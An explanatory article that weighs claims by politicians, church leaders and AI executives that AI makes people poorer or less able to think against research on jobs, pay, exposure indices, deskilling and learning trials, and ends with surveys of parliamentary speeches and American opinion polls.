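# Does AI make people poorer and less able to think? Popular and political claims compared with the research

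## What does it mean to say that AI makes people poorer or less intelligent?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or speech on request, and its best-known forms are assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people use some form of it. Politicians, religious leaders, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have warned that it will make people poorer, weaken their minds, or both. Economists, psychologists and education researchers have collected evidence on how it affects jobs, pay, prices, learning and skill.

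"Poorer" and "less intelligent" can each mean several things, which have to be measured separately before the warnings can be compared with the evidence. For example, a worker can keep her job but find that her wages buy less, and a student can hand in better essays while learning less from writing them. Speakers also differ in how they present the issue (their frame). One may present AI as a threat to workers and another as a source of growth, even if both have the same forecast in mind. The table breaks the two warnings into eight claims.

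| Claim | What would have to be true | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Poorer:** fewer jobs | AI leaves fewer people in work | Employment and hiring |
| Lower pay | AI reduces what workers earn | Pay, adjusted for prices |
| Higher prices | AI raises the cost of what households buy | Prices of the affected goods |
| Gains that go to others | The economy grows but most households see little of it | Workers' share of income; incomes of different groups |
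| **Less intelligent:** less effort on a task | People think less while they use AI | Time spent, steps taken, reported effort |
| Worse unaided performance | People who have used AI do worse once it is gone | A test without AI |
| Failure to learn | People who study with AI acquire less skill | Later tests without AI, on new problems |
| Fall in general ability | A whole population reasons less well | Repeated tests of representative groups over years |

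Each claim compares the world as it is with one in which AI had not spread, which is harder than comparing this year with last. Pay can rise every year even if AI keeps it lower than it would otherwise have been, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Jobs, pay, prices and who gets the gains

Living standards are what a household can consume. The main measure is income after taxes and transfers (payments such as pensions and benefits), adjusted for prices. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calculates *Household disposable income* by adding up wages, self-employment income, pensions, benefits and investment income, then subtracting taxes and social security contributions. Losing a job therefore reduces a household's income by less than the full wage if benefits replace part of it, and a household can be worse off after a pay rise.

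If a worker's pay rises by 3% while prices rise by 4%, the worker can buy about 1% less than before (1.03 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 0.99). Economists call this a fall in real pay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Earnings* (2026) reports that from April to May 2026 average hourly pay rose 0.3%, consumer prices rose 0.5%, and real hourly pay fell 0.1% (the figures are rounded, so they do not subtract exactly). A later release from the agency, *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent* (2026), covers the year to September. Neither fall is evidence about AI, since many things affect pay and prices at once.

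AI can raise or lower living standards by changing prices. Data centres compete with households for electricity, which tends to raise bills, while cheaper translation or legal advice would lower other costs.

The last economic claim is about the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital such as shares, buildings and machines. If AI enlarges the economy but shrinks the labour share, workers may end up with more or less income, depending on which change is bigger. A country's average disposable income can hide the outcome because it includes investment income. The average would rise if AI profits went to a small number of shareholders, even if the median household received nothing.

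### Why exposure is not job loss

Many of the large numbers in arguments about AI and work are measures of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, have built one of the newest. They take 18,796 pairings of an occupation with a task from O\*NET, a US government database of what workers do. For each, several AI models judge whether a current system could at least halve the time the task takes, at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose assistant could do that alone and 0 if AI could not do it. It scores ½ if the saving would need extra software, deeper access to company systems, or the ability to interpret images. The occupation's score is then a sum over its tasks:

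exposure = sum of (share of working time × task score)

If an occupation's workers spend half their time on tasks that score 1, a fifth on tasks that score ½ and the rest on tasks that score 0, its exposure is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0, or 0.6. That does not mean that 60% of the jobs will disappear, or even that AI will do 60% of the work. The ½ is a convention, and Mouchel and colleagues call the credit for software that nobody has yet built "a choice that no data can settle". When they adjust their index to observed AI use, fewer workers are classed as exposed than under the standard 2023 index if the weight is ½, but more are if only direct exposure counts.

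Displacement is the replacement of workers by AI in tasks they used to do. Exposure leads to displacement only if an employer finds the technology worth buying and reorganises work around it. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to records of the assistant Claude showed enough use to register, although people may do some of the others with different products. Workers displaced from a task also don't necessarily lose their jobs. They may take on other tasks, or lower costs may bring in enough new customers for the firm to hire. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* that a high exposure score does not show whether an occupation will disappear, change, or require its members to retrain.

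A job with low exposure to AI can still disappear. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, gives the example of typewriter mechanics, whose trade disappeared because word processors replaced typewriters, even though no machine had taken over the repair work. An index built on lists of existing tasks would have missed this. The ILO concludes that exposure measures "should not be used to forecast job losses" and recommends reading them alongside data on actual employment, wages and adoption.

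### Effort, performance, learning and ability

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person. The practice is older than computers and mostly harmless. One example, from *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, is setting an alarm so as not to forget a cake in the oven. In experiments, reminders can cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. Offloading can also have drawbacks. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) distinguishes what people achieve with a technology from the lasting effects of having used it, and notes that much less is known about those effects.

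Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already had. An accountant who adds up a column on a calculator is offloading, and she has lost a skill only if she can no longer do the sum on paper as well as she once could. A child who uses the calculator before learning to add may never learn the skill at all. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls this "never-skilling" and adds "mis-skilling", in which a doctor absorbs an AI system's errors into later reasoning. The difference between losing a skill and never learning it matters for policy as well as for research, since an adult who has let a skill lapse may recover it with practice, while a child who never learned it may lack the foundation for the next subject. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, make this point about fractions, which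 a calculator can handle but which students must understand to learn algebra.

Offloading does not automatically lead to skill loss either. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to an AI assistant did not measurably lower people's scores when they later worked without it, though those who took complete answers from it tended to do worse.

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output that the person could have rejected. A doctor with all her skills intact may do this at the end of a long shift. It is a failure on one occasion, and a person can overrely on AI often without having lost any skill.

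Assisted performance is how well someone does a task while using AI, and unaided performance is how well they do it without. Suppose a student scores 90 with AI and 60 without it, while a classmate who never used AI scores 70. If the two were equally good at the start, AI has raised the student's assisted performance 20 points above the classmate's score and lowered their unaided performance 10 points below it. A teacher who sees only the 90 would think the student was ahead. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a less stark pattern, in which people with AI did better during the assisted round but had no reliable advantage once they worked alone.

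Whether the student lost a skill or failed to gain one depends on an earlier score as well as the 60. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines learning as K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is unaided capability before a period of AI use and K₁ is unaided capability after it. Here K₁ is 60, and the 90 is not used. If K₀ was 50, the student learned, but only half as much as a classmate who went from 50 to 70. If K₀ was 70, the student lost skill.

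The timing of a test also matters. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) give the example of a student who crams the night before a test, scores well and later cannot recall or apply the material. Learning has to last and carry over to new problems, so they call for later tests of both.

"Less intelligent" ordinarily means more than any of this. It suggests that people at large have become worse at reasoning across many kinds of problems, a much broader decline than a drop in one student's fraction score.

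### What each kind of evidence can show

**National statistics** cover nearly everyone and track the same measures for decades, so they can show whether employment, real pay or the labour share has changed. But they don't separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, trade and migration. Averages can also change because the mix of workers has changed. If low-paid staff lose their jobs, average pay rises among those still employed.

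With **payroll records** from employers or payroll companies, researchers can track pay and hiring each month by age and occupation, and detect changes in one group that would be hidden in the national total. The records rarely show who uses AI or why a firm stopped hiring, so researchers often compare occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. Any errors in the exposure scores therefore affect the results. Researchers also have to rule out other reasons why, say, programmers and nurses might have fared differently.

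**Surveys taken at one moment** can show how common something is and whether two things go together, but not which came first. If heavy AI users score lower on critical thinking, AI may have weakened their thinking, people who dislike demanding thought may turn to AI more readily, or tiredness may cause both. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes surveys that found this pattern but does not treat them as proof of decline. Many surveys also ask people to rate their own thinking, and those ratings may be inaccurate.

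**Before-and-after comparisons** show which came first, but something else may have changed in between. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), adults took tests of verbal comprehension and problem-solving before and after a short period of AI use. Their scores improved, but so did a comparison group's, probably because both groups had practised on the first test. Without the comparison group, the gain would have looked like an effect of AI. Longer studies can also separate passing effects from lasting ones, but *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most long-term evidence on digital technology concerns infants and preschoolers, and mainly television or total screen time.

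**Randomised trials** are the best way to test whether one thing causes another. They assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups should be alike on average in everything except the condition, and researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to it. To compare trials that use different tests, researchers report an effect size, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a gap of 10 points is a d of 0.5. The groups would still overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the better group would score higher than about 69% of the other group.

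Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assign. Most trials of AI and learning assign access to a tool, and people then decide whether to ask it for hints or for answers. A finding that people who asked for answers did worst is therefore open to the same doubts as a survey finding. Losing participants after assignment can also bias a trial. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of 12 practice problems, but people with an AI assistant could solve three without any skill. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the comparison group lost more of its weak performers. The AI group's later deficit was a d of 0.45. When the researchers instead screened people with an unaided pretest, the deficit was 0.20.

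Those experiments lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, and the test followed as soon as the assistant was gone. They can show that a short session with AI changes what people do next, but not that ability declines over years. If every session took another 0.20 standard deviations off a person's ability, a month of daily sessions would leave the average user six standard deviations down, below practically everyone who had never used AI. That has not happened, so the effect must fade or level off at some point, but a 15-minute trial cannot show when. Part of the gap may not be a loss at all, since the comparison group had just practised on its own and the AI group had not. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the effect lasts for hours or days, and whether it grows with daily use. A short trial that finds no harm also cannot rule out harm that builds slowly.

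To detect a fall in general ability, researchers would have to test the same people, or comparable samples, without AI repeatedly over years, and compare heavy users with otherwise similar light users. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) likewise argues that claims about human ability need periodic measurements of what people can do apart from the AI. AI companies hold millions of conversations, but these don't show what users could have done alone. Trials do test people without AI, but the studies Fan classes as strongest tested at most about a thousand people. Fan found no study that supports a claim of either harm or safety for whole populations.

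## Who makes these claims, and how did they develop?

Long before AI, writers warned that new tools would weaken people's minds or that machines would leave workers destitute, but they usually made only one of these complaints. In the past two years, a few campaigners and church leaders have begun to make both at once.

### Earlier fears, and how far they came true

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the god Theuth, who offers writing to Thamus, king of Egypt, as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will appear to know a great deal while understanding little. He was partly right about memory. Performers in some societies without writing could recite poems thousands of lines long, which very few literate people can do. But writing also let each generation start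 from what earlier ones had worked out, which makes a general loss of wisdom unlikely.

The English economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery benefited everyone, but changed his mind in the 1821 edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He imagined an employer who spends £13,000 a year on labour and sets half the workers to building a machine. The employer's profit stays at £2,000, but only £5,500 is left to hire workers the following year, because the rest is tied up in the machine. Ricardo concluded that replacing labour with machines is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". Power looms did ruin Britain's handloom weavers, and British wages lagged behind output for decades before rising strongly later in the century.

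John Maynard Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in 1930, in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*. He meant unemployment that occurs because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. He predicted that within a century living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times higher and people would work about 15 hours a week. Incomes rose roughly that much, but working hours fell far less than he predicted.

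The fear returned in the United States in 1964, when a group of academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machines would break the link between work and income, and asked for a guaranteed income. A national commission on automation answered in 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment was below 4% by then, although some workers, such as lift operators, did lose their trade.

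The fear that technology weakens thinking returned with the internet. In "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", published in *The Atlantic* in 2008, the American writer Nicholas Carr described losing the patience to read long books. His evidence was his own experience, similar complaints from friends, and a University College London study of how visitors to two research websites skimmed from page to page. Carr acknowledged that nobody had yet done the long-term experiments that could settle the question. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported that people remembered less of what they had typed if they expected the computer to save it. This gave some support to a narrower fear about memory, but it did not show a loss of intelligence.

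Adam Smith connected work, wealth and the mind differently from today's critics. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argued that dividing work into a few simple operations made countries richer, but that a labourer who spent his life on those operations lost the habit of using his mind.

### Amodei and the entry-level office job

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, issued the best-known recent warning about work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported on 28 May that he had said in an interview that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. Those words are the reporters' summary, but they also quoted him directly, describing a possible future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows at 10% a year, but "20% of people don't have jobs".

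Amodei based this forecast mainly on how quickly AI models were improving. Anthropic's records at the time showed that people mostly used its models to help with their work, but Amodei expected companies to move towards full automation within "as little as a couple of years or less". As further evidence, the reporters cited job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and the security company CrowdStrike, and their own conversations with chief executives who were looking for ways to replace staff. Amodei also feared that wealth would become concentrated and that ordinary people would lose political leverage once the economy no longer needed their work. As one remedy, Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies receive each time someone uses a model.

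Amodei has changed his position several times since, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low wages. In May he sounded calmer, saying that if AI automated 90% of a job, the remaining 10% would expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. By June he was saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

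Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, publicly disagreed the next month. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory saw no significant effect on American jobs so far and doubted that AI would push up unemployment much over the following year. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since outlined what three levels of AI disruption could do to the US job market. In all these statements, Amodei discusses work, income and power but does not claim that using AI makes people think less well.

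### Sanders: jobs first, with a line or two about learning

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, blames the owners of the technology. On 6 October 2025, his minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. The report estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years. The staff obtained this headline figure by asking ChatGPT to assess job descriptions.

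The staff also cite Amodei's warning, the consultancy McKinsey's 2023 estimate of how much working time AI could automate, and companies' statements to investors and customers. JPMorganChase expected to cut a tenth of its operations staff in the coming years, and the start-up Artisan advertised with the slogan "stop hiring humans". The staff base the claim that workers will not share in the gains on past trends. By their figures, US productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370% since 1973, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. They present the job losses as a possibility and concede that "no one knows exactly what will happen".

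In a Fox News op-ed the same day, Sanders wrote more bluntly that AI and robotics "will allow corporate America to wipe out tens of millions of decent-paying jobs" (quoted in Axios, *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*, 2025).

Sanders widened the complaint in later op-eds. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, written for *The Guardian*, he raised a concern that was more about isolation than reasoning. He argued that how people develop "emotionally and intellectually" depends on their relationships with other people, and asked what happens when teenagers turn to AI for friendship. He cited a poll in which 72% of US teenagers said they had used AI for companionship.

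In another Fox News piece, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders came closer to claiming that AI makes people less able to think. He asked for guardrails so that AI does not harm children's emotional well-being or "their capacity to learn", but cited no research on this point. On jobs, he cited a Stanford paper that found employment had already fallen 16% among younger workers in exposed occupations, and a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, that most white-collar work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. When Sanders discusses poverty itself, he usually asks a conditional question, such as how people will feed their families if AI eliminates millions of jobs.

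Sanders's op-ed for *The Wall Street Journal*, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, doesn't discuss AI's effect on people's ability to think. Its subheading lists what AI kills: "jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race". The op-ed makes one present-tense claim about household costs, that AI "is driving up electric bills". Sanders has introduced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of new AI data centres until national safeguards are in place.

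### "Worker-immiserating" and "brain-rotting"

*Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry* (Gyauch-Lewis and Moran, 2025) made both claims in its subheading a month before Sanders's report. The subheading describes both harms as already happening, calling AI "an oligarchy-enriching, worker-immiserating, energy-depleting, brain-rotting economic bubble in waiting". The article appeared in The American Prospect, a left-leaning US magazine, on 5 September 2025. Gyauch-Lewis and Moran are campaigners at the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises the US executive branch.

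To argue that AI makes people poorer, they describe business owners as eager to replace staff with machines, but cite no study of jobs or wages. They rely instead on a poll in which poorer Americans expected more harm from AI than richer ones did, rising electricity prices, tax exemptions for data centres in 32 states, and the risk that an AI crash would bring down the stock market. To argue that AI makes people less able to think, they cite studies, "including from OpenAI", that link heavy chatbot use to weaker reasoning and social isolation. They also cite a randomised trial from MIT which, in their account, found that repeated use of ChatGPT made people progressively worse at writing, research and coming up with ideas.

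Their purpose was partly electoral. They argued that the Democratic Party and AI were both unpopular, so opposing the AI industry would be good politics as well as right.

### The Vatican

The Catholic Church had raised both concerns earlier, in milder terms. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. The note says that AI is already removing the need for some jobs and that workers often have to adapt to the pace of machines. It warns that if companies use AI to replace workers rather than complement them, the result may be benefits for a few and "the impoverishment of many". It also warns that extensive use in schools could erode students' ability to do some things on their own.

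Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI a theme of his papacy from its first days in May 2025. He said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution with *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical (a formal papal letter on doctrine) on capital and labour. Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican released it ten days later as *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Its stated subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence".

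Leo discusses the mind and work in neighbouring passages. Paragraph 140 covers ready answers and the desire to ask questions. Paragraphs 150 to 153 cover deskilling, jobs and wages, and a later passage covers greater poverty and inequality. Deskilling is part of both debates because a worker who loses a skill may also lose the pay that went with it.

### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump and host of a popular right-wing podcast, worried about AI's effect on office jobs before most politicians did. When Axios interviewed him for its May 2025 article, he predicted that administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30 would be "eviscerated" and that this would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

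Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, organised the event. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists attendees including religious leaders, actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

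*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders told the audience that regulating AI is neither a progressive nor a conservative issue, but "as American as apple pie". Bannon said that Americans are "not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". They disagreed sharply about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. In these remarks both men talked about who controls AI, and neither argued that it weakens people's thinking.

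### Speakers in other countries

Geoffrey Hinton, the British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers. He said "it will make a few people much richer and most people poorer", and blamed the economic system for this rather than the technology.

Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund, was more guarded. She wrote in January 2024 that AI would probably worsen inequality in most scenarios, citing her staff's estimate that almost 40% of jobs worldwide were exposed to it. In China, Chen Deli, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, told a conference in November 2025 that AI could begin to threaten jobs within five to ten years and take over most remaining work in the following decade.

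In an open letter in June 2025, academics in the Netherlands urged universities to stop adopting AI uncritically. They argued, among other things, that it undermines students' learning and critical thinking.

| Speaker | Work and income | Thinking and learning |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025–26 | Mass loss of office jobs may come within years | No claim in the statements above |
| Gyauch-Lewis and Moran, 2025 | AI is "worker-immiserating" | AI is "brain-rotting" |
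| Sanders, 2025–26 | Nearly 100 million US jobs could go; young workers are already losing out | Brief mentions of children's development and learning |
| Hinton, 2025 | Most people will become poorer | No claim in that interview |
| Dutch academics, 2025 | Not their main subject | AI undermines learning and critical thinking |
| Leo XIV, 2026 | Deskilling, jobs, wages, poverty and inequality | Ready answers and the desire to ask questions |
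| Bannon, 2025–26 | Entry-level jobs will be "eviscerated" | No claim in the statements above |

### The case against the warnings

Some AI executives promise that AI will make people richer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a 2024 essay called *The Intelligence Age* that if a lamplighter could see today's world, "he would think the prosperity all around him was unimaginable". The lamplighter's job vanished, and hardly anyone would want it back. Altman expected AI to change the labour market considerably, but doubted that people would run out of useful things to do. He supported this with the historical argument that earlier technologies also destroyed occupations, and the descendants of the people who lost them are far better off. He also offered a response to the worry about thinking, predicting that every child would have a virtual tutor able to teach any subject at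 the child's own pace.

Elon Musk agrees with the pessimists about jobs. He said in 2024 that "probably none of us will have a job" because AI and robots will supply whatever goods and services people want. Senate HELP Committee minority staff quote this remark as evidence of the danger. Musk and Sanders both describe a future with little paid work, but they disagree about whether people without wages would receive any of the output.

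Several governments have taken the optimistic side. US Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI would make American workers more productive and that he expected them to gain higher wages and better benefits. At the same summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi acknowledged that job loss was the disruption people feared most, but said history showed that "work does not disappear due to technology". He argued that the nature of work changes, so governments should invest in retraining.

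Other opponents question the motives of those giving the warnings. Saying that a product is powerful enough to replace half of junior office staff also advertises it, and strict rules may suit a company that can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals can. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to shape the rules in its favour. Sacks was responding to an essay about the dangers of AI in general, not a forecast about jobs.

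People who are not friends of the industry share this suspicion. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that some people see talk of an AI apocalypse as more hype that distracts from effects on a human scale. Amodei anticipated the charge in 2025 and pointed out that a tax on AI revenue was not in his own economic interest.

In September 2026, after AI companies had asked for slower development, President Trump called the industry's warnings exaggerated. He too was talking about safety and competition with China, not about jobs or learning. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters. NPR also quoted Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. Johnson supported some guardrails but wanted the companies to be responsible for safety.

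A stronger objection accepts that AI is powerful. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it transformative, expect it to keep improving fast, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the timing of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. Before a firm can replace a department, it has to find out which tasks the system does reliably, rearrange the work around it, and decide who answers for mistakes. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor used electricity as a precedent. Factories gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. They had to redesign their buildings and production lines before output rose much, and that took decades.

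The three researchers also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended tasks, which make up much of office work. If they are right, rapid progress on checkable tasks is a poor guide to how soon an accountant or a manager will be out of work.

They differ from Amodei on this point. In the sequence Axios set out in 2025, employers notice the savings "almost overnight" and replace people en masse. In May 2026 Amodei made a calmer argument, that people's remaining tasks would expand to fill their time. As Lichtenberg observes, this argument also depends on markets and workers having time to adjust, but Amodei has said repeatedly that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind.

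Sanders's staff share part of the researchers' premise. They write that nothing about technology's effect on society is inevitable, and that the outcome for workers depends on "a set of choices" corporate executives are now making. Kapoor and his co-authors would use the time allowed by slow adoption to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Sanders doubts that executives will give workers any time, and would first stop companies from building data centres.

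## How common are these views in parliaments and among the public?

Members of parliament rarely discuss AI and work, and when they do, most parties present AI as an opportunity. The public is more pessimistic. In American polls, at least seven in ten people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. On this question, at least, Sanders is closer to the average American than to the average legislator.

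### Counting speeches in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) uses 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Germany, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The study needed official records that separated one speech from the next, so the parliaments are not a random sample. Where a parliament has two chambers, the study uses the lower one, so the American speeches come from the House of Representatives and exclude senators such as Sanders.

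They first searched the speeches for words about AI, automation and algorithms in many languages, which produced 19,411 candidates. They kept the word lists broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out the candidates that connected AI with work. That left 5,317 speeches, or about one in 285 of all the speeches searched. In 3,076 of them, the speaker linked AI directly to matters such as jobs, wages or skills. In the others the link was looser, for example through productivity.

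The model then labelled each speech for diagnosis and for remedy. The diagnosis is what the speaker thinks AI means for work: a threat, an opportunity or both. The remedy is what the speaker wants done, in four categories:

- enablement and investment, such as support for firms that adopt AI
- regulation and restriction, such as workplace safeguards or a moratorium
- training
- compensation, such as unemployment insurance, a basic income or shorter working hours

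Separate labels distinguish a politician who fears job losses and wants retraining from one who has the same fear but wants a ban.

To check the model, a researcher labelled 538 speeches by hand and agreed with it in 97.8% of cases on whether a speech concerned AI and work. The F1 scores for diagnoses and remedies were 0.89 and 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. A second person labelled 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty and agreed on relevance in 85.8% of cases. Errors of this size are unlikely to reverse the large differences between parties, but they could distort a rare category such as compensation. The model did not receive the speaker's party, but a speech often reveals it, so associations between parties and positions in the model's training data may have affected the labels.

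### Most parties present AI as an opportunity

The share of speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore grew from about 0.2% of all speeches to about 0.6%.

Enablement and investment made up 55.2% of the remedies that speakers mentioned, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Compensation includes the wage insurance and basic income that Amodei has called for. In an exploratory breakdown of the regulation category, Chueri and Törnberg found that 36.1% concerned copyright and the creative and media industries, while 27.2% concerned safeguards against job loss. Such safeguards therefore account for only about 6% of all remedies.

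Parties raise the subject about equally often but describe it very differently. The percentages below cover speeches with a clear diagnosis, and they overlap because a speaker can see both a threat and an opportunity.

| Party family | Diagnosis | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often threat than opportunity | Regulation and enablement about equally |
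| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement and investment |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement and investment |

Radical-right parties describe AI much as mainstream conservatives do. This is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to support the radical right, which gives these parties a reason to campaign against AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that adoption fits easily with the parties' language of national strength and the danger of falling behind, while workplace regulation does not. Bannon's warnings about office jobs are therefore unusual for the radical right, at least in parliaments.

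Governing parties were also more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after the researchers accounted for party family, country and year. This does not show that taking office makes politicians more favourable to AI.

Speeches are an incomplete guide to politics because politicians also make their case in interviews and on social media, and coalition talks, courts, unions and employers all affect which laws pass. The study also covers only work, so it doesn't measure how often legislators claim that AI harms children's learning or people's ability to think.

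### What Americans expect

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports trends from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the exact questions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats several questions from a 2025 poll of the same title. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports an annual survey conducted with Bentley University. Fox News polled registered voters.

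| Pollster and latest date | Question | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | Will AI lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the US over 20 years? | Fewer: 64% (August 2024) | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March 2026 | Will advances in AI lead to a decrease in job opportunities, an increase or not much difference? | Decrease: 56% (April 2025) | 70% |
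| Gallup, 2026 | Effect of AI on the number of US jobs over ten years | Fewer: 73% (2025) | 79% |
| Fox News, 17–20 April 2026 | Does AI help or hurt US job creation, or make no difference? | – | Hurts: 56% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Will AI do more good than harm in education, or more harm than good? | More harm: 54% (April 2025) | 64% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | The same question about "your day-to-day life" | More harm: 44% (April 2025) | 55% |
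| Gallup, 2026 | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | More harm: 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? | More concerned: 37% (2021) | 52% |

Pessimism about jobs and education has clearly grown, but overall attitudes have changed less steadily. Pew's measure of concern had already reached 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since, while Gallup's measure of harm was 40% in 2023, then fell and rose again. Young adults account for much of the recent change. Among Americans under 30, the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that by October the share of adults who expected AI to have a negative effect on schools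 over the next 20 years had risen sharply.

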